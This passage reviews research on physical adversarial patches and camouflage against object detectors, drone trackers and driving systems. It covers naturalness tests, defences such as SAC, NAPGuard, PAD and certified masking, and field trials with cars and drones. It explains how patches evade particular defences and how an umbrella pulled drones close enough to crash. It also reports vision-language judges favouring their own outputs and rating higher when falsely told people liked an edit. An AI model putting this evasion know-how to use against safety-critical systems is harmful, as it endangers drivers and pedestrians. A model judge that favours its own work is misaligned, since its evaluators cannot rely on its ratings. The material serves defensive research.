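The participants then compared the adversarial umbrella with eight commercial ones. About 13% picked it as the most eye-catching and 5.9% as the most suspicious (an appendix gives 5%), while 26.7% found none of them suspicious. *FlyTrap* concludes that about 95% of people did not find the adversarial umbrella suspicious, but those who picked another umbrella as the most suspicious may have had doubts about this one too. If the suspicion votes had been spread evenly, each umbrella would have received about 8%, so the adversarial one was a little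 less suspicious than average. It was also slightly more eye-catching than average.

A better test would give people a task unrelated to the object. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) used a suitable design, though it is about hazards rather than adversarial objects. Ten students looked at scenes for ten seconds each, expecting to say afterwards which they liked most and least, so nothing directed their attention to danger. Researchers testing adversarial objects could set the same task, then ask participants if anything had seemed unusual, and only afterwards mention the object.

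At the other extreme, participants in the *IAP* user study knew exactly what to look for. The study showed 28 people with a machine-learning background pairs of images, one clean and one with a patch. They correctly picked out 4.2% of IAP's patches and 94.5% of those from an older attack, MPGD. If experts can't find a patch, a passer-by is unlikely to. However, participants could also answer that both images looked clean, as a cautious person would when unsure, so the study doesn't show whether they would have done better than chance if they had to choose one. It also tests whether people can see a patch at all, not whether a visible patch passes as an ordinary part of the scene.

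### What the question should be

Sato and colleagues asked people only whether a picture contained a stop sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) asked 121 participants whether they saw a normal sign and whether the image looked realistic. When shown Sato-style signs that kept the word "STOP", 68% recognised a stop sign and 63% found the image realistic. Only 21% saw a normal sign when shown the paper's own attack, DiffSign.

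The researchers attribute DiffSign's stealth partly to elements such as pandas, which make the signs resemble everyday artwork. But a panda would still look odd on a road sign, and a question about realism may not reveal this.

In other studies, participants compare several objects. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), participants saw a real photograph and three edited vehicles, and picked the edit that looked most natural in the scene. All three edits came from versions of the same method, which kept the vehicle's structure and the strength of the attack similar. Differences in either could otherwise have influenced the choice. But participants had to pick one edit even if all three looked strange.

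Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set a stricter standard. Their 346 participants passed tests of colour vision and comprehension, then rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs each, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The usual statistical test looks for a difference between the two averages, but a small study can easily miss one. Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the averages differ by more than a set margin. An attack passes only if the data rule that out:

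$$|\mu_{real}-\mu_{modified}|\leq 0.2$$

All six attacks in the study failed by a wide margin. The best, AdvPP, averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs in the same experiment. The worst, NCF, averaged −1.69, compared with 1.03. These attacks recolour or redraw a picture instead of inserting an object, so the scores don't carry over to patches, although the same test would work for them. The participants had also just practised spotting altered images, so the study measures whether people can find a change when they are looking for one.

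### Automatic ratings

A full SCOOTER study of one attack costs about £215, which is one reason researchers use software to estimate what people would say. Li and colleagues trained a network on their own ratings for this purpose. For each image, it estimates the probability $p_\ell$ that a person would choose rating $\ell$, and the predicted score is the average:

$$\hat y=\sum_{\ell=1}^{5}\ell\,p_\ell$$

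Training rewards the network for matching both the mean and the spread of people's ratings, and for relying on the parts of the image that people looked at. The table compares the network with other measures by rank correlation, which is 1 when a measure orders the images as people do and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

| Measure | Simulated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | 0.46 | 0.36 |
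| LPIPS | 0.10 | −0.27 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, trained on the ratings | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Li and colleagues' network | 0.75 | 0.43 |

An ordinary network trained on people's ratings did nearly as well on simulated images, so most of the improvement there came from training on the ratings. On 504 real photographs, the new network lost less accuracy than the ordinary one, but its score of 0.43 is too low to decide whether a particular object looks natural. LPIPS, which DynamicPAE uses in its realism term, had almost no relation to people's ratings of the simulated cars, so a good LPIPS value is weak evidence that people would find a patch natural.

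Fazlija and colleagues found similar problems with attacks that changed the whole image. NCF, the attack that people found easiest to spot, had the best combined score across eight measures of image quality and variety. TOPIQ, the measure that agreed best with people, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with their ratings of individual images.

### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models can judge whether an object makes sense in a scene as well as how its pixels look, and SceneTAP and MAGIC both used them to score naturalness. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o nearly the same instructions as their human participants. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real. For four of the six attacks, it rated 89% to 95% of the altered images as modified, but for AdvPP it caught only 29%. Its average rating for the AdvPP images was 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people's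 was −0.52. GPT-4o can therefore reject clumsy alterations cheaply, but its approval is weak evidence that the subtle ones, which most need checking, look real.

GPT-4o is old, but newer models are also inconsistent. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) tested five judges of edited images, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. Swapping the order of two candidate images reversed up to 60.9% of a judge's decisions, whereas repeating the same question reversed 1.0% to 10.5%. All five judges gave higher ratings when falsely told that most people liked an edit.

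Adding a small sticker to the image changed GPT-5.5's score for preservation of detail by an average of 1.95 points out of 10, about twice the change from asking again. Huang and colleagues treat the sticker as irrelevant because it doesn't alter the requested edit, but a judge could reasonably count it as an unwanted change. The effect of order is therefore better evidence of bias.

The risk grows when one model both designs an insertion and grades it, as GPT-4o did in SceneTAP. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's work. All 12 favoured their own captions, even after correcting for how generous each judge was and how good each model's captions were. Combining several judges reduced the bias. Nobody has shown that models also favour their own choice of where to put a sign,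 but using an independent judge would remove that possibility.

Repeated attempts make a wrong approval more likely, even with a separate judge. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts an unnatural insertion 20% of the time. If a program makes up to five independent attempts, all of them unnatural, and stops at the first approval, it has a 67% chance of accepting one. Researchers who use such a loop should have people, or at least a different model, rate the final images.

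Scoring guides written for ordinary image editing can also measure the wrong thing. *Chameleon* (2026) scores how well an object keeps its identity, matches the picture's style and blends with the surrounding light and texture, but not whether it makes sense in the scene. The instructions in *PhysInsert* (2026) give a low score to an object so similar to its surroundings that it is hard to identify. This penalises hidden objects for blending in, although it is sensible for images meant to show off an insertion.

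### Software that looks for patches

Some defences look for unusual texture. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, while Jedi looks for areas with high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are:

$$H=-\sum_k q_k\log_2 q_k$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of pixels in the area with brightness level $k$. A plain white wall has an entropy of 0, and an area that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. Many optimised patches have high entropy, but so do leaves and gravel. Such defences depend on the patch being measurably unusual.

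Other defences locate patches and cover them before the detector runs. SAC uses a network trained to outline patches, and NAPGuard uses one trained to draw boxes around them. PAD looks for regions whose content doesn't match their surroundings, aided by a general segmentation model. NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that differ from clean images. These methods rely to different degrees on the patch looking strange, depending on what they have learned.

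Certified masking does not depend on the patch's appearance at all. The program makes many copies of the photograph, each with a different part covered, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. If $x$ is the clean photograph, $x'$ the patched one and $m$ a mask that covers the patch, then

$$(1-m)*x'=(1-m)*x$$

When a mask covers the patch in one copy of the image, the detector gives the same output for that copy as it would have given without the patch. Because the patch's location is unknown, the program has to combine the results from all the copies. Against a patch that hides people, it can keep every person detected in any copy, but this produces more false detections.

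The guarantee holds only if the patch is no larger than the program is designed to handle, the person is still recognisable in the masked copy, and nothing outside the patch has changed. A real object that casts a shadow beyond the mask would not strictly meet the last condition.

### Natural-looking patches and patch defences

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares 11 defences, including those above. The table gives the detectors' average precision (AP) for people wearing each patch, so a higher number means a better defence. AdvPatch is Thys and colleagues' unconstrained patch, and the diffusion patch comes from *Diffusion to Confusion*.

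| Patch | No defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.89% | 52.37% | 68.36% | 74.36% | 72.32% |
| NatPatch | 73.48% | 73.47% | 83.15% | 81.26% | 80.50% |
| Diffusion patch | 71.23% | 71.42% | 84.59% | 74.01% | 81.32% |

The defences raised AP much less for the natural-looking patches, which the researchers describe as a defence failure. But those patches had lowered AP far less to begin with, so there was less to recover. With PAD or NutNet, the detectors were better at finding people with natural-looking patches than people with AdvPatch.

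If AP without any patch were 90%, NAPGuard would have recovered roughly 72% of the loss from AdvPatch, 47% of the loss from NatPatch and 15% of the loss from the diffusion patch. PAD would have recovered roughly 61%, 59% and 71% of the same losses. On this estimate, natural appearance would have weakened NAPGuard but not PAD.

The benchmark also measures the overlap between the region that a defence flagged and the true patch, which shows the same pattern and doesn't depend on the attack's strength. For SAC, the overlap was 21% with AdvPatch but only 0.07% with NatPatch and 1.3% with the diffusion patch. For NAPGuard, it fell from 65% with AdvPatch to 11% and 35%. For PAD, it changed little, at 21%, 25% and 19%. PAD detects things that are separate from their surroundings, such as a picture of a dog on a shirt, even though such a picture can evade a program that has learned what patches look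 like.

PAD is slow, however, taking about 32 seconds per image, and in tests with printed patches it often misidentified people as patches and covered them.

Some of the weakness is also due to narrow training. When the researchers retrained NAPGuard on 94 kinds of patch, AP rose from 71% to 86% for the diffusion patch and from 79% to 85% for NatPatch, but the training data included both attacks. The two attacks held back to test generalisation, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, don't aim for a natural look, so the retrained detector might still miss a new kind of natural-looking patch.

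An attacker who knows which defence is in use can design a patch to evade it. A smoother pattern gets past LGS, for example, and SAC is also easy to bypass. Lowering a patch's entropy to evade Jedi tends to weaken the attack, so Jedi can be useful even when it fails to detect the patch.

The certified methods did worse than the best learned ones in ordinary tests. Against one patch from the unconstrained attack T-SEA, YOLOv3 had an AP of 69% with the certified defence ObjectSeeker, 87% with the learned defence NutNet and 32% with no defence. The benchmark did not test the certified methods against natural-looking patches, but their guarantee would be the same for those patches.

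All these defences perform poorly when the pattern extends beyond a small region. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested patterns that cover whole garments. AP fell below 5.32% with every defence except adversarial training, while random textures reduced it only slightly. Masking works poorly against such clothes because covering the whole pattern also covers most of the person.

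Software can also look for an attack's effects instead of the object. VOGUES, a defence tested in *FlyTrap*, checks whether what a drone is tracking behaves consistently over time. It raised an alarm in 3.7% of cases with normal tracking and 88.8% of cases with the original attack, but also in 66.3% of cases with an ordinary umbrella. When the researchers redesigned the pattern to keep the tracking consistent, alarms fell to 52.4%. An alarm threshold that tolerated ordinary umbrellas would therefore miss most of the redesigned attacks.

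### Signs of editing

Software or a careful person can look for traces of editing around a digitally added object. *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)* (2026) includes a checklist for people who label manipulated images, and many of its items correspond to steps of compositing. The edges of an added sign may converge on a different vanishing point from the road's, which means the homography is wrong. One object may be bright on the left while its neighbours are bright on the right. A pasted object may have a halo, stay sharp while things at the same distance are blurred, or lack a shadow where it touches the ground.

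These signs can show that an image was edited, but not whether the edit was an attack. A harmless advertisement pasted into a street scene would have the same faults, and a perfectly composited adversarial patch might have none. The checks are most useful for screening training photographs or submitted images, where an unexpected edit is a reason to look more closely.

Checks for faulty lighting, faulty perspective or editing don't work on a real object in front of the camera, because its light and perspective are real and the photograph is unedited. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake legal evidence, let participants give reasons for judging an image false, including faulty edges, faulty lighting and "content contradicts common sense". Only the last would still help someone spot a real object, such as a strange sign in the street.

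## Whether the attack still works across a real scene

A photograph shows a patch from one position, but cameras pass a real patch on a sign or wall at many distances and angles, and the attacker can't redraw the pattern for each view. A patch that measures 80 by 80 pixels in a picture taken head-on from two metres measures only 20 by 20 from eight metres. From eight metres and 60 degrees to one side, it measures about 10 by 20, which is about 3% of the original number of pixels.

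An average success rate hides these differences. A patch that succeeds in 50% of pictures might work in every second frame at any distance, or it might always work beyond 20 metres and never closer. A car approaching a stop sign would probably detect it in both cases, but for different reasons, and a small improvement to the attack could matter much more in one case than the other.

Yuan and Zhang therefore measure a patch's operational envelope, which is the set of viewing conditions under which a fixed patch succeeds:

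$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta \mid S(\theta)=1\}$$

Each $\theta$ is one combination of the camera's direction, its position relative to the object and its lens settings. $\Theta$ is the set of all combinations tested, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds with $\theta$ and 0 if it fails.

### Attaching the patch to a rebuilt surface

Yuan and Zhang's program, AdvScene, first rebuilds a clean scene from photographs with Gaussian splatting. An existing attack then optimises a flat patch for one chosen view, called the anchor view. AdvScene attaches the patch to the object in the 3D scene, renders the scene from many other positions and runs the model under attack on those images.

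The attachment is the hard part, because the program has only one picture of the object with the patch on it. Many tools for editing Gaussian scenes use diffusion models, which redraw a region until it looks right to a person. A redrawn patch could look almost the same but no longer fool the model under attack, because the attack depends on small colour differences that people barely notice. This risk is a reason for Yuan and Zhang's design, but they didn't test it by trying such an editor.

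The method uses two groups of Gaussians. For those already on the object's surface, the program changes only colour and opacity. These are often too large or too sparse to reproduce a detailed pattern, so the program adds many new ones in the patch area. Without constraints, the new Gaussians could reproduce the anchor view perfectly while hovering in front of the object, and the patch would appear to detach when the camera moved. The program therefore fits a plane to the visible front of the object and places the new Gaussians on it. After every optimisation step, it pulls back any that have slid too far along the plane or drifted off it.

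Two losses control what the anchor view looks like:

$$L_{patch}=\frac{\sum M\,|I-I^{*}|}{\sum M},\qquad L_{keep}=\frac{\sum (1-M)\,|I-I^{0}|}{\sum (1-M)}$$

$I$ is the current rendering, $I^{*}$ is the picture with the patch, $I^{0}$ is the rendering of the clean scene and $M$ is the patch's mask. The sums run over all pixels. The first loss makes the patch area match $I^{*}$, and the second keeps everything else as it was. For other views, there is no picture of the patched object to copy, so the program only penalises changes outside the area where the patch should appear.

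When Yuan and Zhang removed the new Gaussians, the average error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333. When they instead stopped the existing Gaussians from changing, it rose to 0.180. The evidence for the other safeguards is weaker. Removing the penalty for changes in other views hardly affected any of the measured errors. Removing $L_{keep}$ should have increased the error outside the patch, but that error fell from 0.028 to 0.001, and the paper doesn't explain why.

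### Printed patches in seven scenes

Yuan and Zhang checked the renderings against photographs of three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. For each object, they optimised a patch to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label, then printed the patch, attached it and photographed the object from many positions. For every photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the AdvScene version from the same place. They also tested a flat overlay, which transforms the patch to match the view and pastes it onto a rendering of the clean scene.

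These are the attack success rates:

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
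| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The overlay's predictions were least accurate within one metre and beyond 45 degrees. The real patch succeeded in only 0.19% of photographs there, a rate that is possible only with more than 500 photographs. In 500 such views, the overlay would predict about 300 successes, but the real patch would succeed about once.

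Yuan and Zhang's explanation is that an overlay can keep a patch looking as if the camera were in front of it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the real patch had its highest success rate at the same steep angles when the camera was between one and three metres away. The groups may well contain different objects. A book allows more close views from the side than a road sign does, so one or two patches that failed from the side could account for most of the near-zero result. A homography fitted to the object's outline, as in REAP, might also have done better than this overlay.

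Yuan and Zhang calculate agreement by subtracting the difference between two success rates from 100%. Overall, AdvScene's agreement with the printed patches is 99.30% and the overlay's is 93.54%. Both figures overstate accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The overlay's prediction was too low in six of the eight groups and too high in the other two. AdvScene predicted a success rate of 42.17% for the most distant head-on views, where the real rate was 24.70%. The average absolute error across the eight groups was 6.3 percentage points for AdvScene and 19.0 for the overlay.

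AdvScene's success rate was closer to the real patch's in five groups. Beyond three metres, the flat overlay was closer, probably because small errors in the reconstruction or the estimated camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. The comparison uses only success rates, so the real and rendered patches may have succeeded in different pictures within a group.

### Distance, angle and patch design in 87 scenes

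Yuan and Zhang then tested patches in 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of objects filmed from all sides, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's driving recordings. The patch normally covered 20% of the object. For each scene, they varied nine properties of the view one at a time, such as distance, height and direction. They used 91 values for each property and three noisy copies of each, which made 2,457 pictures per scene.

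On CO3D, patches meant to produce a particular label worked best near the anchor view, and their success dropped sharply as the camera turned, moved around the object, or moved closer or farther away. Patches that only had to cause any wrong label, or hide the object from a detector, worked over a wider range of views. Rolling the camera had little effect because it barely changes the patch's size or shape in the image. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed when the camera was too far away or too far to one side. Round patches did about as well as square ones.

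Yuan and Zhang plot these results as curves without stating the rates, so the test with printed patches gives the clearest figures on distance. For nearly head-on views, the success rate fell from 60.71% at one to three metres to 24.70% beyond three metres. The larger test changed one property at a time, so it can't show how well the attack works when a patch is both far away and at an angle, as a roadside sign usually is.

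In another test, a patch optimised for a book in one scene almost never produced the intended label on books in other scenes. Its success rate there was close to that of using no patch. An attacker who wants a particular label may therefore have to design the patch for the exact object and place.

In the Waymo scenes, the envelope was asymmetric because a car sees a roadside sign from one side of the road. Moving the camera one way makes the sign easier to see, while moving it the other way makes the sign look narrower or pushes it out of the picture. The attack also weakened faster than on CO3D, and the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR were vulnerable from different views. These results are less certain than the CO3D ones, partly because Yuan and Zhang recommend trusting AdvScene mainly at short and medium distances, and a car's camera is rarely within three metres of a sign. Another reason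 is that the printed patches attacked a classifier, whereas the Waymo patches attacked detectors.

Patches needed expectation over transformation (EOT) to work away from the anchor view. EOT with rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5% helped slightly. Rotations of up to 20 degrees and sizes from 70% to 125% helped a great deal, but widening the ranges to 30 degrees and 60% to 140% gave no consistent further improvement. The stronger settings also used more sample views at each step, so the wider range may not explain all of the improvement.

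The printability and smoothness penalties mattered little, although more smoothness helped slightly at some distances. The patches were placed directly in the reconstructed scene and never printed, so these tests could not show whether penalising unprintable colours helps when patches are printed.

The result most relevant to blending in is that a third penalty, which limits the overall size of the pixel changes, barely shrank the envelope at any weight tested. Yuan and Zhang conclude that a patch can be less visually aggressive without losing much of its range. However, they didn't ask people to rate the patches, and none of the patches had to look like an ordinary object, so AdvScene's findings are about conspicuous patches.

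### A full-size car and a moving camera

AdvScene doesn't vary the weather, shadows or time of day. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, wrapped a Peugeot 307 in adversarial camouflage and photographed it outdoors. The wrap covers the whole body in a bold pattern, so it isn't meant to blend in.

In simulation, the camouflage raised YOLOv5's miss rate from 28.78% to 59.50%. On the real car, the miss rate rose from 3.87% to 17.00%. The newer YOLO11 missed the camouflaged real car only 7.35% of the time, and two other detectors missed it slightly less often than the plain one. Di and colleagues took the two sets of photographs about a week apart, so differences of a few points may come from the weather or the camera positions.

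Di and colleagues had designed the real wrap's pattern for a different car and an older detector, then stretched it to fit the Peugeot and enlarged it from a design for a 1:24 model, so outdoor conditions alone don't explain the drop from simulation to reality. In the evening, YOLOv5 missed the car in 7.6% of photographs, less than half the daytime rate. Di and colleagues suggest that a camera captures less of the pattern in dim light. This fits Wang, Long and colleagues' videos of MotionPatch clothing, in which the detector found the pedestrian more often at night than by day.

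*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test filmed from a car as it approached a person holding a printed patch. YOLOv4-tiny detected the person with a confidence above 0.9 when they held blank paper, but missed them for more than two seconds over the last four metres when they held the patch. The car must have been moving at less than two metres per second, about walking pace. The detector wasn't controlling the car, so the video doesn't show whether a driving system would have braked.

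### When a missed sign doesn't change the driving

*Dynamic Deception* (2026) distinguishes model-level tests, which check only the detector's output, from system-level tests, which check whether the detector's error changes the vehicle's behavior. The results can differ because a driving system tracks objects across many frames and predicts their movement before deciding what to do.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested three published attacks that hide stop signs. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often four detectors found them. They then fed those rates into a simulated driving system with tracking, planning and control. The simulated car never ran a stop sign in ten runs for each setting at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, although one attack had a success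 rate of 71.2% on the detector alone.

That 71.2% failure rate overstates the patch's effect. It is an average over nine stretches of road, and the detector, YOLOv2, couldn't detect even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. The clean sign's failure rate, calculated the same way, is 66.4%, so the patch added less than five points.

Another attack, on YOLOv3, failed to hide the altered sign at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had registered it before the car had to brake. The simulation may make tracking a little easier than it is on a real road, because it drops detections at random, whereas real misses often come in consecutive frames.

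Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the distances and sign sizes that matter for braking. The redesign raised the rate of stop-sign violations by about 70%, presumably percentage points, since the earlier attacks had caused none. The original failures therefore don't show that the driving system was safe from patches.

### Production cars that remember signs

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the same three attacks on four production cars. They used a stop sign and a 25-mile-per-hour sign, optimised the patches on two public detectors and ran every combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

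Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which tested how well the attacks transferred between research models.

Wang, Xie and colleagues found part of the reason by showing each car a sign for one to three seconds and then hiding it. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign a minute later and forgot it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch must work during the whole approach, because one short detection is enough to defeat it. They estimate the chance of this as

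$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i\right)^{d/(nvt)}$$

Here, on the $i$-th of $n$ stretches of road, $f_i$ is the share of frames in which the patch hides the sign. The car can detect a clean sign from distance $d$, travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to memorise a sign, so it gets $d/(vt)$ chances to memorise the sign.

One attack with full access to the detector had an average success rate of 56.8% per frame. It hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and the formula gives an overall success rate of 6.6%. The formula treats the chances as independent, so the true rate would be higher if a patch that works on one stretch tends to work on the next.

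An attack is also more likely to work on a faster car, which has fewer chances to recognise the sign. Suppose the car can see the sign from 50 metres, needs one second for each chance to memorise it, and misses it 90% of the time at each chance. The attack succeeds only if the car misses every time. At 30 miles per hour, the car gets about four chances and the attack succeeds 68% of the time. At 5 miles per hour, it gets about 22 chances and the attack succeeds 9% of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, so some of the attacks that failed might succeed more often in ordinary traffic.

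Memory also can't explain every failure. One of the four cars dropped the sign from memory within 20 seconds, yet all six attacks on it failed. Those patches may not have transferred from the public detectors to the car's model.

A car's memory of signs helps an attack that makes it see a sign that isn't there, because the attack only has to succeed once, briefly. Wang, Xie and colleagues compared two attacks from the same earlier paper, both with full access to the detector. The formula gave 45.1% for hiding a sign, and its counterpart gave 87.6% for making one appear. MAGIC's street patches and Sato and colleagues' generated stop signs also make the car see signs that aren't there. Wang, Xie and colleagues didn't test a disguised patch, but a car that remembers signs could be more vulnerable to one than a frame-by-frame success rate suggests.

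### Attacks that do change behaviour

Newer driving models often go straight from camera images to a planned path, without a separate step that detects signs. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests a fixed patch on four such models in simulation. The patch succeeded against all four on one recorded drive, but one model's collision rate over the full set of drives was at most 3.7%. Success in a single scene was again a poor predictor of success across scenes. On that single drive, a patch of random texture also counted as a success against one model, although it caused no additional collisions.

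A changing view can also help an attacker. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern on a vehicle that shifts the vehicle's apparent position by a different amount from each angle. As another car drives by, these shifts together look like believable but false movement, which can pass through tracking and prediction and lead to a harmful decision. The tracker might more easily reject larger errors that jump from frame to frame.

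In *Beyond Crash* (2026), patches steered a small physical vehicle left or right as intended in every run, in two environments. A phone screen displayed the patches and switched between them during the drive, so the result doesn't show what a fixed object could do.

### Objects that look more ordinary

The patches on stop signs and the wrap on the Peugeot were conspicuous. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) instead used the NatPatch method to make patches based on pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear. They attached these to a stop sign in front of a small model vehicle and recorded the confidence of the vehicle's detector for 15 seconds at a time. They used plain white and black squares as controls.

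At 30 centimetres, the detector's confidence was 0.78 without a patch. The large natural-looking patches lowered it by 0.32 to 0.36 and the white square lowered it by 0.27, so covering part of the sign could account for more than three quarters of the patches' average effect. The patterns mattered more at the small size, where the natural-looking patches lowered confidence by 0.13 to 0.22 and the squares had almost no effect.

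At 60 centimetres, the large black square worked better than any of the three patterns. At 90 centimetres, patterns of every size lowered confidence by about 0.02 at most. A picture of a bear also looks out of place on a stop sign. Neither the vehicle nor the sign moved, and D'Urso and colleagues didn't test whether the vehicle would have stopped.

The adversarial umbrella in *FlyTrap* is an object people might carry, and it changed the behaviour of complete systems. A tracking drone tries to keep the box its tracker draws around a person at a constant size. The umbrella's pattern makes the tracker draw the box too small, so the drone behaves as if the person had moved away and flies closer. The pattern has to keep working as the distance shrinks, so *FlyTrap* optimises it for the whole approach.

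When the researchers had full access to the tracker, the umbrella attack always pulled their own drone dangerously close. It also affected three commercial drones whose software they couldn't inspect, and in some demonstrations the drones crashed or the researchers captured them. The umbrella has an advantage over a small patch on a road sign because it covers much of the person and the attacker can point it at the camera.
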